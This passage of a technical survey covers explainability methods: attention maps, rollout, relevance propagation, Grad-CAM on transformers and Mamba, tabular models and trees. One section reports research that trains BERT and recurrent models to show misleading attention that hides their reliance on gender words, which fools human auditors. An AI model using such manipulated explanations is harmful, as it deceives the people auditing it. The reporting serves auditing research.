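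Multiple heads make the weights even harder to read. If one head gives a word 0.9 and another gives it 0.1, the average of 0.5 describes neither. In *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019) trained BERT, a text transformer, to tell surgeons from other physicians by their biographies. On average across the heads, 13.9% of the classification token's attention went to gender words such as "she" and "Mr", but in the head with the highest share, 99.7% did. The same model could therefore reassure or alarm an auditor, depending on which figure the software displayed.

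The link between positions and original inputs also weakens with depth. *On Identifiability in Transformers* (2019) measured how much each input token contributes to the numbers at its own position. The median share was down to 30.6% after the first layer, and attention mixed the tokens strongly from the third layer on. The original token was still generally the largest single contributor, and it often remained identifiable even when the other tokens together contributed more. A position deep in the network therefore keeps some connection to its starting token, but a bright cell there may reflect information from other tokens.

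The claim that larger weights mean larger influence fails in the example with 0.9 and 0.1, but such cases could be rare in practice. In *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, Abnar and Zuidema (2020) tested the claim on a small six-layer transformer trained to predict whether the next verb in a sentence should be singular or plural. People know which word matters in this task. After "the key to the cabinets", for example, the answer depends on "key". They replaced each word in turn with a blank, measured how much the probability of the correct answer changed, and compared these changes with the attention weights. The rank correlation was 0.69 in the first layer, −0.11 in the third and 0.29 in the last.

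An attention map on a transformer clearly meets only the first of the three conditions of applicability, because the weights exist. Its positions correspond only approximately to positions in the input, and less closely in deeper layers. The weights are part of the system that makes the decision, but the map omits the values, the residual connections and the small networks between attention steps, which the system also uses.

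### The dispute of 2019

The best-known dispute about attention as explanation mostly concerned an older kind of model. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) worked mainly with recurrent networks. These networks process a text word by word, here in both directions, and produce a list of numbers for each position. A single attention layer takes a weighted average of these lists, and a classifier turns the average into a prediction. The tasks included classifying film reviews and hospital discharge notes, answering questions, and judging whether one sentence follows from another.

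Jain and Wallace reasoned that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of importance, and different weights should lead to different predictions. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. Between attention and gradients, τ was 0.37 on film reviews, but only 0.08 and 0.13 for the two classes of messages about hockey or baseball. When they replaced the recurrent network with a simple layer that handles each word separately, τ rose to about 0.65 on both tasks. This suggests that much of the disagreement arises because the recurrent network mixes information from different words before the attention layer. The weights then apply to mixed representations, while the heatmap displays them on single words.

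To test the other expectation, they kept the rest of the trained network fixed and changed only the attention weights. In one negative review, the original weights emphasised the word "waste" and an alternative set emphasised "was", but the output was 0.01 with both. Shuffling that review's weights at random changed the output by a median of 0.006. They also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the original ones while changing the output by no more than 0.01, and for many texts they found very different ones. In notes on patients with diabetes, however, moving attention away from a few telltale words did change the prediction, probably because those words determine it.

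Jain and Wallace acknowledged that gradients are not a gold standard, that rankings of many irrelevant words add noise to the correlation, and that a prediction may have more than one good explanation.

Serrano and Smith (2019) used an easier test in *Is Attention Interpretable?*. They asked only whether the weights rank the inputs to the attention layer itself by importance, not whether they rank the original words. They set chosen weights to zero, rescaled the rest to sum to one, and checked whether the model's decision changed. In recurrent models that weight the sentences of a document, removing the sentence with the highest weight usually had more effect than removing a random one, but in 84% to 90% of test documents neither removal changed the decision. This is partly expected, since a document about sport may contain several sentences that are each enough to classify it.

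Serrano and Smith then removed items in order of importance until the decision changed, because a good ranking should require few removals. Sixteen of their models mixed information between words before the attention layer. In ten of these, ranking by gradients required fewer removals than ranking by attention for more than half of the documents. In models without such mixing, attention generally did as well as gradients or better. They concluded that attention is a noisy predictor of importance and should not be used to justify a decision.

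In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) accepted Jain and Wallace's correlation results but objected to their tests with altered weights. A trained model computes its attention weights with parameters learned together with the rest of the model, so weights inserted by hand, separately for each text, do not belong to any model. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that people use attention as one possible explanation, so the existence of another does not make it false. They proposed four tests of their own.

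One test was to train models with all attention weights fixed to be equal. On a news task, the F1 score, a measure of accuracy between 0 and 1, fell only from 0.964 to 0.960. They argued that if a model does not need attention, its weights are no evidence of whether attention explains anything. On diabetes notes, where attention did help, the score fell from 0.775 to 0.706. Another test retrained the same model from eight random starting points to see how much the weights vary with the starting point alone. The weights were surprisingly stable on sentences from film reviews but varied widely for patients without diabetes, so the divergent weights that Jain and Wallace found for those patients are less striking.

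They also trained an adversary, a complete second model that had to copy the first one's predictions while using different attention weights. How easily attention can change depends on the task. On full film reviews, the two sets of weights differed by 0.405 out of a possible 0.69, with no loss of accuracy. But for most tasks, weights from a trained model could not diverge as far as Jain and Wallace's hand-inserted ones without affecting the predictions. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) later tried to train such adversaries for question answering and sentence inference, and could not get them to produce different weights.

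The remaining test used the weights in a simpler network that processes each word without its neighbours. If the weights pick out useful words, they should improve this network's performance. The table lists the network's F1 scores.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes notes | Anaemia notes | Film review sentences | Full film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All equal | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
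| Learned by the simpler network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original recurrent model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Trained adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights helped on every task, and the adversary's weights usually hurt performance, so learned attention is not arbitrary. This is weaker evidence that attention explains the original model. Weights that help a different network show that the highlighted words are informative about the task, but a model can still base a particular prediction on something else. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that the answer depends on whether someone wants a plausible explanation or a faithful one, and that their adversaries are a reason for caution if someone hopes to find the one true explanation in the weights.

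Pruthi and colleagues then showed that a developer can train a model to display misleading weights. They chose a set of "impermissible" words, such as gender words, and added a penalty to the training objective:

R = −λ log(1 − a)

Here a is the share of attention on the impermissible words, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is 0.69λ when these words get half the attention and 0.01λ when they get 1%. It applies only to the attention weights, so the model can still use the words in any way that the weights don't reflect.

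In one task, biographies were labelled male or female based only on their pronouns. A recurrent model classified all of them correctly and put 96.8% of its attention on the pronouns. Without pronouns, a model of the same design reached only 63.3% accuracy. After training with a penalty on attention to the pronouns, that attention fell to less than a millionth of one percent, and accuracy stayed at 100%. The method worked less well on a sentiment task, where a simple model lost accuracy along with the attention, dropping from 70.7% to 48.4%, while BERT stayed above 90%.

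Recurrent models avoided the penalty by copying information from the impermissible words into neighbouring positions before the attention layer. When Pruthi and colleagues set the attention on the pronouns to exactly zero, the recurrent model was still right more than 99% of the time. The accuracy of a simpler model, which could not pass information between words, fell to about 50%. Training had given that model much longer vectors for the pronouns, which made up for their tiny weights, as in the 0.1 × 5 example.

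They also showed highlighted biographies to three graduate students and asked whether gender had influenced each prediction of surgeon or physician. The students answered yes for 66% of the predictions with the original weights and for none with the manipulated weights, although the model still relied on gender. The students rated the manipulated highlights almost as trustworthy as the original ones, at 2.67 against 3.00 on a scale from 1 to 4. The sample was very small, though the students agreed almost perfectly with each other.

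The same method worked in translation. In an English-to-German system, the penalty cut attention on the matching source words from 20.6% to 7.0%, while the BLEU score, a standard measure of translation quality, fell only from 24.4 to 23.7. Removing attention altogether lowered the score to 14.9. So attention still improved the translations even when it mostly fell on words other than those a bilingual reader would expect.

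These results mean that attention maps cannot prove a model should pass an audit, at least when the auditor does not know how the developer trained it. They do not show that ordinary models have misleading weights, because the models in question were trained to hide something.

### Attention rollout and relevance

Abnar and Zuidema's attention rollout tries to correct for mixing across layers and for residual connections. It averages the heads of each layer into one table W and then averages W with the identity matrix I, which gives each token a weight of one for itself and zero for the others:

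A = 0.5W + 0.5I

Rollout multiplies the resulting tables from the last layer down to the first. *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (2022) describes this as a sum over paths. The strength of each path from a final position back to an input token is the product of the weights along it, and the token's score is the sum of the strengths of all its paths.

For example, suppose a transformer has two tokens and two layers. In the second layer, token 1 has an attention weight of 0.9 on itself and 0.1 on token 2, so a map of this layer makes token 2 look unimportant. In the first layer, token 1 has weights of 0.2 on itself and 0.8 on token 2, while token 2 has weights of 0.4 on itself and 0.6 on token 1. Correcting for residual connections changes token 1's weights to 0.95 and 0.05 in the second layer and to 0.6 and 0.4 in the first, and raises token 2's first-layer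 weight on itself to 0.7. Two paths lead from the final position of token 1 to the input of token 2, with strengths of 0.95 × 0.4 = 0.38 and 0.05 × 0.7 = 0.035. Rollout adds these to give token 2 a share of 0.415, about four times its attention weight in the last layer.

Abnar and Zuidema also proposed attention flow, which treats the weights as the capacities of pipes and calculates the largest flow that can pass from a final position to each input token. A path can therefore carry no more than its smallest weight. In their test with singular and plural verbs, the correlation between last-layer scores and the effect of blanking out words was 0.29 for raw attention, 0.71 for rollout and 0.70 for flow. On a sentiment task with DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, they compared the scores with gradients instead, and the correlation rose only from 0.09 for raw attention to 0.13 for rollout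 and 0.14 for flow. Rollout may therefore help a lot when one word decides the answer but very little otherwise.

Rollout still assumes that attention combines linearly from layer to layer, that all values are equally large, that all heads matter equally, and that the residual connection always accounts for half of the result. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, also object that rollout cannot separate evidence for a class from evidence against it, and that it produces the same map for a given image whichever class a user asks about. As with Eigen-CAM, the target score does not enter the calculation.

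Chefer and colleagues' method assigns the target class a relevance of 1 and works backwards, dividing each unit's relevance among its inputs in proportion to their contributions so that the total stays the same. Residual connections make this unstable. If inputs of 100 and −99 add up to 1, a proportional division gives them relevances of 100 and −99, and such numbers can grow from layer to layer. Chefer and colleagues rescale the relevances to keep them within bounds.

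They then combine the relevance R of each attention weight with its gradient ∇A, which measures how the target score would respond to a small change in that weight. The table for each layer changes as follows:

- Rollout: I + the average over heads of A
- Chefer and colleagues: I + the average over heads of the positive part of (∇A × R)

Both methods multiply these tables across the layers and take the row of the classification token. A head with no effect on the target now adds nothing to the map, and the map differs between classes. Some papers use the name Grad-CAM for a simpler method that weights attention by its gradient alone.

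Unlike an attention map, this method needs gradients and a propagation rule for every operation in the network. It also drops negative products, so, like Grad-CAM, it leaves out evidence against the class. Multiplying tables across layers still assumes that shares combine linearly, and drawing the result over an image assumes that each score belongs to the patch where its token began.

Eshghi and colleagues report that the method outperformed attention-only baselines on vision transformers and a text task, and that its inventors later extended it to models that combine images with text. Chefer and colleagues tested it in three ways: outlining objects in photographs, removing parts of an image in order of relevance, and matching the passages that people had marked as decisive in a text. Only the removal test addresses faithfulness, since the other two measure agreement with people.

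### Attention sinks and high-norm tokens

The softmax function makes the weights in each row sum to one, even when no token contains anything useful to the head. Trained language models often put much of this weight on the first token of a text. In 2023 Guangxuan Xiao and colleagues called such tokens attention sinks. When they replaced the first four tokens with line breaks, the models still gave the line breaks heavy weight, which suggests that position matters more here than meaning.

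The values at a sink are often very small, so a weight of 0.9 there may add almost nothing to the result. The sink is still the brightest spot in a raw map, and if a program stretches the weights over the full colour range, every other word looks pale. Removing the sink from the display makes the other words easier to see, but their relative brightness still has all the problems described above.

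In a text generator, each token can attend only to itself and to earlier tokens, so the first token is available to every position and the last one only to itself. Abnar and Zuidema warn that both attention rollout and attention flow will favour early tokens in such models, and advise correcting for the number of tokens that each position can use. They ran their analysis on models without this restriction.

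In vision transformers, the same kind of problem appears as bright specks in empty parts of a picture. Timothée Darcet and colleagues, also in 2023, traced these specks to patch tokens whose vectors have an unusually large magnitude, or norm. In DINOv2, a large vision transformer from Meta, about 2% of patch tokens had norms roughly ten times those of the rest. These tokens tended to be in uniform areas, such as sky or a plain wall, where neighbouring patches contain much the same information. Tests found that they held less information about their own patch than ordinary tokens did, and more about the image as a whole.

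A high-norm token is a clear case of a position that no longer corresponds to its input. The model may well use the token, so its high weight can reflect real use. But the heatmap draws that weight over a patch of sky, and a reader will conclude that the model used the sky when it used a summary of the whole image stored there. Darcet and colleagues added a few spare tokens, called registers, to the input during training. The models then stored such information in the registers, and the specks largely disappeared from the maps. This remedy requires retraining, so it doesn't help someone who has to explain an existing model.

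### Attention in large language models

Most of the 2019 experiments used small classifiers with a single attention layer, so their results may not carry over to models that generate text. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) still calls the question contested. It points out that earlier studies mostly examined encoder models, which classify text rather than continue it, and relied on measuring how much predictions changed when the weights were altered.

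The paper examines the question in four text generators (GPT-2, OPT-1.3B and two versions of LLaMA-3.2). Its experiments shift attention while the model runs, confirm that 16% to 24% of it has moved to other tokens, and then check whether the model's behaviour changes in the predicted direction. This is a stricter test than correlating weights with importance scores, since two quantities can be correlated without one causing the other. It is also stricter than checking whether the output changes at all, because almost any disturbance inside a language model can alter its next word.

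The size of these models also makes it hard to choose which map to show. The larger LLaMA model in the study is small by current standards, with 3.2 billion parameters. It still has 28 layers with 24 heads each, so a single input produces 672 tables of weights, and every new word adds a row to each. Someone who looks through enough of these tables will probably find one that highlights the expected words.

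## Neural networks and data without an image grid

Grad-CAM requires feature maps. A vision transformer has none, so an engineer must choose some of its internal activations and arrange them as a grid before applying the formula. State-space models have no explicit attention weights, and a plain fully connected network that processes a table of blood tests has neither attention weights nor a grid.

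### Making a grid out of tokens

ViT-B/16, a standard vision transformer, cuts an image of 224 by 224 pixels into 196 patches and adds a classification token. It has 12 layers, and in each layer every one of the 197 tokens is a list of 768 numbers. Running Grad-CAM on it takes these steps:

1. Choose a layer and, within it, the quantity that will stand in for the feature maps.
2. Remove the classification token, which corresponds to no part of the image.
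3. Arrange the other 196 tokens in a 14 by 14 grid, in the order in which the model cut out the patches. The 768 numbers then serve as 768 channels.
4. Get one weight per channel from the gradients, either by averaging them over the patches or by taking those of the classification token alone.
5. Add up the weighted channels and finish the map as for a convolutional network.

*Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers*, by Casey Wall and colleagues, describes six quantities that could be used in the first step. The table lists them in the order a layer computes them.

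| Quantity | What it contains | What serves as channels |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens after the first normalisation | Each token's numbers, rescaled, before the attention step | The 768 numbers |
| Attention weights | The shares in which each head mixes the tokens | The heads |
| Head outputs | Each head's weighted average of values | The numbers in that average |
| Tokens after the second normalisation | The tokens after attention and a residual connection, rescaled | The 768 numbers |
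| Output of the small network | What the layer's small neural network computes from each token | The 768 numbers |
| Output of the layer | The tokens after the second residual connection | The 768 numbers |

A map made from attention weights shows how strongly the classification token draws on each patch, while a map made from tokens shows what the numbers at each patch's position contribute. Wall and colleagues expect quantities taken later in a layer to be less closely tied to location, because the attention step has already mixed the patches. This ordering holds only within one layer, since even the tokens after the first normalisation in layer 10 have gone through nine rounds of mixing.

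Twelve layers, six quantities and two ways to weight the channels give 144 possible maps for a single image and class, and raw attention adds more. Wall and colleagues count well over 100 plausible maps for this model. They drew maps for a photograph of a terrier that the model had classified correctly. Some covered the dog, others covered its surroundings, and a few looked almost like the inverse of the dog. The middle layers often gave more convincing pictures than the last one. An author who looks through several maps and prints the one that covers the dog has chosen it for its plausibility, and readers can't tell this from a caption that says only "Grad-CAM".

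### Why maps of the last layer can be blank

A standard vision transformer passes only the classification token to its classifier. Changing a patch token's values after the last layer would therefore not change the score, so the gradient at every patch is zero. Grad-CAM averages these gradients over the patches to weight each channel, so every weight is zero and the map is blank. MMPretrain's *Class Activation Map (CAM) Visualization*, part of the manual for an image classification toolkit, warns users not to choose the output of the last attention block for this reason. The tokens at the start of that block are still usable because the classification token takes information from them within the block.

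Taking the weights from the classification token avoids the blank map, but it creates a worse problem at the output of the last layer. If the gradient at the classification token is 2 in some channel and a patch has the value 5 in that channel, the patch gets 2 × 5 = 10 units of heat, although setting its value to zero would leave the score unchanged. The same problem occurs in the blocked network of Taimeskhanov and colleagues, except that here the classifier uses none of the patch values in the map. The heat may still fall on the object, because it measures how well a patch's values match a pattern that would raise the score if it appeared in the classification token.

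The Swin Transformer avoids this problem because it averages its final tokens and applies a linear classifier to the average, the design for which class activation mapping is exact. However, a map drawn just before the averaging divides the score exactly among tokens, not among regions of the image, because each token also contains information from other patches.

Some methods for transformers avoid the choice of a single layer. *LeGrad* (Bousselham, Boggust and colleagues, 2024) takes the gradient of the score with respect to the attention weights, uses that gradient itself as the heatmap, and combines the results from all layers. Cheng and colleagues (2025) show examples in which Grad-CAM misses the object and attention rollout fails to distinguish one target from another, but their paper introduces a rival method, GradToken.

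### The audit of published maps

To find out how researchers handle these choices, Wall and colleagues searched Google Scholar on 17 April 2026 for papers from 2021 onwards that mentioned both Grad-CAM and vision transformers. They kept about 550 papers from three open sources: the Computer Vision Foundation's collection, the NeurIPS proceedings, and the journal IEEE Access. They found that 175 of these applied Grad-CAM or a related method to a transformer, and they read all 175.

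| What the paper cited or explained | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Only Grad-CAM or related methods for convolutional networks | 101 | 58% |
| A justification of its own, or an adaptation it named as its basis | 26 | 15% |
| A work with an adaptation, without stating that it used it | 18 | 10% |
| Only the software library pytorch-grad-cam | 17 | 10% |
| No earlier work on Grad-CAM | 13 | 7% |

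Of the 26 papers in the second row, 13 each set out a distinct adaptation, and the other 13 followed one of those. Eight followed ALBEF, a model that links images with text, and three followed the version in Chefer and colleagues' paper. Two other adaptations were each followed by one paper, and the remaining nine by none, so researchers have not settled on a standard version.

Even some of the 13 adaptations are vague about which quantity they use. Chefer and colleagues compared their own relevance method with a Grad-CAM map built from the classification token's attention in the last layer. They described this as the best way they had found to build one. Where their method does better, the result therefore applies to only one of many possible versions of Grad-CAM.

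The software makes it easy to apply explanation methods without asking whether the results explain the model. pytorch_grad_cam's *XAI Recipes for the HuggingFace Image Classification Models* covers eight model families, including convolutional networks and transformers, and notes that users often ask how to apply these methods to a particular model. The recipes get the code to run, but Wall and colleagues point out that the library gives no theoretical reason to count the result as an explanation of a transformer.

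Of the 175 papers, 135 used the maps only as illustrations, 17 used them for measurement, and 23 built them into a working system, for example to decide which patches to mask or where to begin outlining an object. In those 23, an arbitrary choice of layer can change the system's results as well as the map.

Wall and colleagues acknowledge that the audit has limits. It covers three sources and one search, and it counts many variants as Grad-CAM and many designs as vision transformers. Where papers were unclear, the reviewers had to judge what the researchers had probably done. Some researchers may have used a well-defined procedure in their code without describing it in the paper. Most importantly, the audit did not test faithfulness. A carefully specified map can be misleading, and a map from one of the 101 papers could be a good one. The audit shows that readers usually cannot tell which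 calculation produced the map.

Wall and colleagues think an engineer can adapt Grad-CAM to transformers in several defensible ways but must specify which one, because the name alone does not identify a calculation. This seems right for maps that use quantities the classifier depends on, but it should not extend to the last-layer maps described above, because documenting those maps does not connect them to the score.

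### When words attend to patches

Of the 175 papers, 54 applied Grad-CAM to vision-language models, which process images together with text. For these models, the map shows which image regions matter for the match between the image and particular words, rather than which regions support a class, as it would for an ordinary classifier.

Many of these models use cross-attention, in which words supply the queries and image patches supply the keys and values. The table of weights has a row for each text token and a column for each patch. The result of the step is a new list of numbers for each text token, so nothing after it can fill an image grid. Wall and colleagues therefore find only two usable quantities in a cross-attention step: the image tokens that enter it and the attention weights. For text token j and patch i, one version of the map is

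M(j, i) = the positive part of Σₕ αₕ × Aₕ(j, i)

Here Aₕ(j, i) is the weight head h places on patch i when updating text token j, and αₕ is the gradient of the matching score averaged over the patches in that row. The heads take the place of channels. Other versions multiply each attention weight by its own gradient instead of an average, which is also how HiResCAM differs from Grad-CAM.

Wall and colleagues drew these maps for BLIP, a model that predicts whether a caption matches a picture, using the caption "A dog on a white bed". The highlighted region changed with the word and the layer. In the late layers, maps for ordinary words became diffuse or vanished, because the matching score comes from the text's classification token and the gradients of the other tokens approach zero.

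ALBEF averages over the heads and the words to get a single map for a caption. A later paper on finding objects from descriptions criticizes this for giving every word the same influence, so that "a" and "on" count as much as "dog". A reader who sees heat on the bed also can't tell from the average whether the model linked that region to "bed", "white" or "dog".

The choice of target score matters as well. CLIP, another vision-language model, encodes the image and the text separately and compares the results, so it has no cross-attention to display. One adaptation for CLIP, called CLIP-ES, starts from the softmax of the scores for a list of text labels. With only two labels, whose scores are Y₁ and Y₂, the softmax score of the first is s, and its gradient is

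∇s = s(1 − s) × (∇Y₁ − ∇Y₂)

Rescaling the heatmap removes the factor s(1 − s) and leaves the difference between the two gradients. So a map for "dog" shows what favours "dog" over the other label on the list. If an engineer changes that other label from "cat" to "bed", the map for "dog" can change even though the image and the model stay the same.

Many newer models that answer questions about pictures process image patches and words as tokens in one sequence. The attention row for a generated word then covers the patches, the question, the words generated so far and any attention sinks. A heatmap over the picture shows only the patches' part of that row. After rescaling, the heatmap looks equally vivid whether the patches received most of the attention or almost none.

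### State-space models

Mamba, a design from 2023, processes a sequence without computing attention weights. It keeps a running state and updates it with each token, so the computation it needs grows in proportion to the length of the input, whereas for attention it grows with the square of the length. Researchers have used Mamba for text, images and proteins. *Evaluating protein binding interfaces with PUMBA* (2025), which applies it to predicted contacts between proteins, notes that Mamba has no ready-made attention maps for explaining its outputs.

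Ali, Zimerman and Wolf (2024), in *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models*, showed how to derive such tables. Within one channel, the core of a Mamba layer computes

hₜ = Aₜhₜ₋₁ + Bₜxₜ and yₜ = Cₜhₜ

where xₜ is the input at position t, hₜ is the state and yₜ is the output. Aₜ controls how much of the old state remains, Bₜ how much of the new input enters, and Cₜ what the layer reads out. The model computes all three from the input. Substituting each state into the next turns the output at position i into a weighted sum of the inputs up to that position, in which input j has the weight

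α(i, j) = Cᵢ × Aᵢ × Aᵢ₋₁ × … × Aⱼ₊₁ × Bⱼ

For example, suppose there are three tokens, every quantity is a single number, every B and C is 1, A₂ is 0.5 and A₃ is 0.2. The third output then gives a weight of 1 to the third input, 0.2 to the second and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 to the first. The table of these weights resembles the attention table of a text generator, in which each position can use only itself and earlier positions.

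Unlike a transformer, Mamba applies no softmax, so the weights in a row need not sum to one, and some can be negative. Ali and colleagues took absolute values before drawing the tables, which makes a negative weight look the same as a positive one. A small vision version of Mamba also has 384 tables per layer, one for each channel, while a transformer of similar size has three, one for each head. To apply attention rollout, Ali and colleagues average the tables over all channels, so positive and negative weights can cancel.

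ViM, the vision version of Mamba, reads an image's patches as a sequence and places the classification token either in the middle or at the end. Averaged over a whole test set, patches closer to that token in the sequence influenced it more. When the token is in the middle, those patches come from the central rows of the image, where photographers tend to put their subject, so a map can look sensible partly because of the token's position. With this placement, a program that removes the first token, as is usual for transformers, would leave the classification token in the grid and shift the upper half of the map by one patch, without producing an error.

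Ali and colleagues tested their maps by blacking out patches and measuring average accuracy over a range of removals. When they removed the most relevant patches first, using raw attention for both models, Mamba scored 17.3% and a comparable transformer 20.7% (lower is better). When they removed the least relevant patches first, Mamba scored 34.0% and the transformer 40.8% (higher is better). Mamba lost more accuracy in both tests, but Ali and colleagues suggest this may only mean that it copes worse with black patches. They warn against using such figures to call one model more explainable than another.

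The derived table also omits much of the layer, including the small convolution that mixes neighbouring tokens before the state-space step and the gate that multiplies the result afterwards. *Explaining Modern Gated-Linear RNNs via a Unified Implicit Attention Formulation* (2024) derives a different table that includes more of these components, and extends the approach to two other designs, RWKV and Griffin. It shows six attention maps for the same ViM model, which has no explicit attention weights. Each derivation gives a raw, a rollout and a class-specific map.

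Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues (2024), in *MambaLRP*, object that these maps share the known weaknesses of attention as an explanation. Their method instead propagates relevance backwards from the score, as Chefer and colleagues do, and the total relevance should again stay the same from layer to layer. Multiplying each quantity by its gradient breaks this rule at Mamba's gate. If the gate multiplies 3 by 2 and the score is the product, 6, the first factor gets 3 × 2 = 6 and the second gets 2 × 3 = 6, for a total of 12 instead of 6. Their method counts only half of each and treats A, B and C as constants for the given input. The shares then add up to nearly the whole score, but they leave out the effect a token has by changing A, B or C for other tokens.

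*Bridging Human and Model Attention* (Stefani, Parpaiola and colleagues, 2026) compared maps for convolutional networks, vision transformers and ViM with recordings of where people looked. It used methods from the Grad-CAM family for the convolutional networks, relevance propagation for the transformers and MambaLRP for ViM. ViM's maps matched human gaze well on medical images. On natural images, they covered much the same area as the gaze recordings, but the intensities were almost uncorrelated. Fitting the method to the model is sensible, but because the two change together, either could cause the differences. Agreement with human gaze also measures how plausible a map is rather than how faithful it is to the model.

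### Tables drawn as pictures

In a table of patient records, each row is a case and each column a measurement, and swapping two columns loses no information. Convolution relies on neighbouring values belonging together, so a convolutional network needs someone to decide which columns are neighbours. In 2019 Alok Sharma and colleagues published DeepInsight, which makes this decision automatically:

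1. Describe each column by its values in all the training cases.
2. Place the columns as points on a plane, so that columns with similar values lie close together.
3. Lay a pixel grid over the plane and assign each column to the pixel it falls on.
4. Draw every case as a picture in which the brightness of a pixel shows the value in that column. If several columns share a pixel, use their average.

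Other methods use different layouts. IGTD (2021) assigns each column its own pixel, and SuperTML (2019) prints the values as digits on a blank image.

Grad-CAM runs on the resulting network without adaptation, because the network has feature maps and makes the decision itself. A list of pixel positions records where each column sits in the image, but the heatmap is much coarser than that list. If 20,000 gene measurements fill a picture of 224 by 224 pixels and the last feature maps have 7 by 7 cells, each cell covers about 400 genes on average. A bright cell therefore identifies a group of neighbouring genes, and a gene may be highlighted only because it lies next to an important one.

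The layout determines which columns are neighbours. Suppose 16 columns form a 4 by 4 picture, the last grid has 2 by 2 cells, and the network relies on a single column, kidney function. The cell that lights up covers kidney function and three neighbouring columns. If the engineer lays out the table again and retrains the network, kidney function may light up with three different columns. t-SNE, which DeepInsight often uses for the layout, usually starts from random positions, so two runs can produce different pictures from the same table. The layout also determines how much space a group of columns takes up, so the size of a bright region has no medical meaning.

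Such a map can still be useful if it isn't read as a picture. DeepInsight puts columns with similar values together, so a bright cell may point to a group of genes that rise and fall together. DeepFeature, a follow-up method from 2021, selects the genes under the bright regions for further study. An engineer could also repeat the analysis with several layouts and keep the columns that are bright each time. But if the aim is to score each column, the map is an unnecessary step, because the network's gradient can be computed directly at every input pixel.

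### Signals with a real time axis

Grad-CAM can be applied to any input in which position has a meaning, not only photographs. In *Explainable AI for Intraoperative Motor-Evoked Potential Muscle Classification in Neurosurgery*, Parduzi, Wermelinger and colleagues (2025) developed models to identify which of four muscles an electrical response came from. Surgical teams record these responses to check that the nerve pathways still function. The researchers developed the models with 36,992 signals from one hospital and tested them on 24,298 from another.

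One convolutional network received each signal as 1,600 successive measurements, and its filters slid along the time axis. Its Grad-CAM map was a strip over time, with most of the heat between 20 and 60 milliseconds, when the muscle responds. Another network received an image with time on one axis and frequency on the other. This image resembles a DeepInsight picture, but both axes are physical quantities, and any laboratory using the same settings would produce the same image. In this network's Grad-CAM maps, the heat began at higher frequencies for muscles of the hand and foot than for muscles closer to the trunk.

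A random forest took five summary measurements of each signal as input, including its delay and main frequency. These measurements have no time axis, so Parduzi and colleagues explained the model with SHAP, the approach behind KernelSHAP and TreeSHAP. The delay contributed most to the output, followed by the main frequency. The researchers regard the agreement between SHAP and Grad-CAM on frequency as a cross-check. This agreement is good evidence that frequency helps to tell these muscles apart, but weaker evidence that either explanation is faithful, because the two methods explained different models with different inputs.

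Even when the grid is meaningful, Grad-CAM can highlight cells that did not affect the score. The time-frequency network ends in global max pooling, which keeps only the highest value of each feature map, so the score depends on one cell per map. Grad-CAM at the last convolutional layer still colours the whole map, and heat away from those cells shows only that a filter responded there.

### Attention over columns

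Transformers for tables need no invented layout. FT-Transformer, which Yury Gorishniy and colleagues published in 2021, turns each column into a token and adds a classification token. An attention map is then a list of named columns with their weights, which a bar chart displays better than a heatmap. Gorishniy and colleagues ranked the columns by averaging the classification token's weights over heads, layers and many cases. They compared this ranking with a permutation test, which shuffles one column at a time and measures how much worse the predictions become. The attention ranking agreed with the test about as well as a standard gradient method did, and took much less computation. This supports using attention as a rough guide to which columns matter overall, but it is weak evidence that attention is reliable for a single patient, because averaging over many cases can hide large errors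 in individual ones.

Some designs send only part of the table through attention. TabTransformer, from 2020, turns categorical columns, such as occupation or marital status, into tokens, while numerical columns such as income go directly to the final classifier. If such a model rejects a loan application because of low income, its attention map still divides all its weight among occupation, marital status and the other categorical columns. The weights exist, correspond to known columns and belong to the system that made the decision, but they cannot show that income decided the case.

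TabNet (2019) ties its weights more closely to the input. At each of several steps, it multiplies the columns by a mask that sets many of them to zero. A mask value of zero guarantees that the column does not enter that step, which a small attention weight does not. But a high mask value does not show how much the column changed the output, or in which direction.

The 2025 version of TabPFN processes the training cases together with the new case and passes information between rows as well as columns. Its classification of a patient as high-risk therefore depends partly on the records of other patients, which a chart of attention over the patient's own columns does not show.

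## Trees, kernel machines and rules

Many organisations rely mainly on traditional models rather than neural networks. Nakandala, Saur and colleagues (2020), in *A Tensor Compiler for Unified Machine Learning Prediction Serving*, cite an analysis by Amazon Web Services in which such models made up 50% to 95% of an organisation's machine learning applications. The share may have changed, but lenders, insurers and hospitals still use decision trees and related models, often for decisions they must explain.

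Trees, kernel machines and rules usually have neither feature maps nor attention weights over parts of the input. Gradients are useless for trees but work well for some support vector machines.

### Why a tree's gradient is zero

A decision tree divides all possible inputs into regions and gives every input in a region the same score. Suppose a lender's tree uses only income. It scores an applicant 0.8 if her income is at least 30,000 and 0.2 otherwise, and the lender approves scores above 0.5. For an applicant who earns 31,000, a slightly higher or lower income would leave the score at 0.8, so the gradient of the score with respect to income is zero. But if her income fell by 2,000, her score would drop to 0.2 and the lender would reject her. A method based on this gradient would therefore assign income zero importance, even though income alone determines the score.

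The gradient is zero at every income except 30, where the score jumps and no gradient exists. *Frequently asked questions (FAQ)*, in the manual for the widely used gradient library JAX, discusses a function of this shape because the zeros confuse users. It explains that zero is correct, since a gradient measures the effect of an infinitesimal change. JAX also returns zero at the jump itself, by convention.

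Adding more trees does not help, because each tree is constant between thresholds, and so is the average that a forest computes or the sum that boosted trees compute. Nakandala and colleagues tested ensembles of 500 trees with up to eight splits on a path. Each such tree can contain 255 thresholds, so the ensemble can contain 127,500. Its score plotted against income is a staircase, though the steps may be small enough to look like a smooth curve. The gradient is zero on every step and does not reflect the jumps between them.

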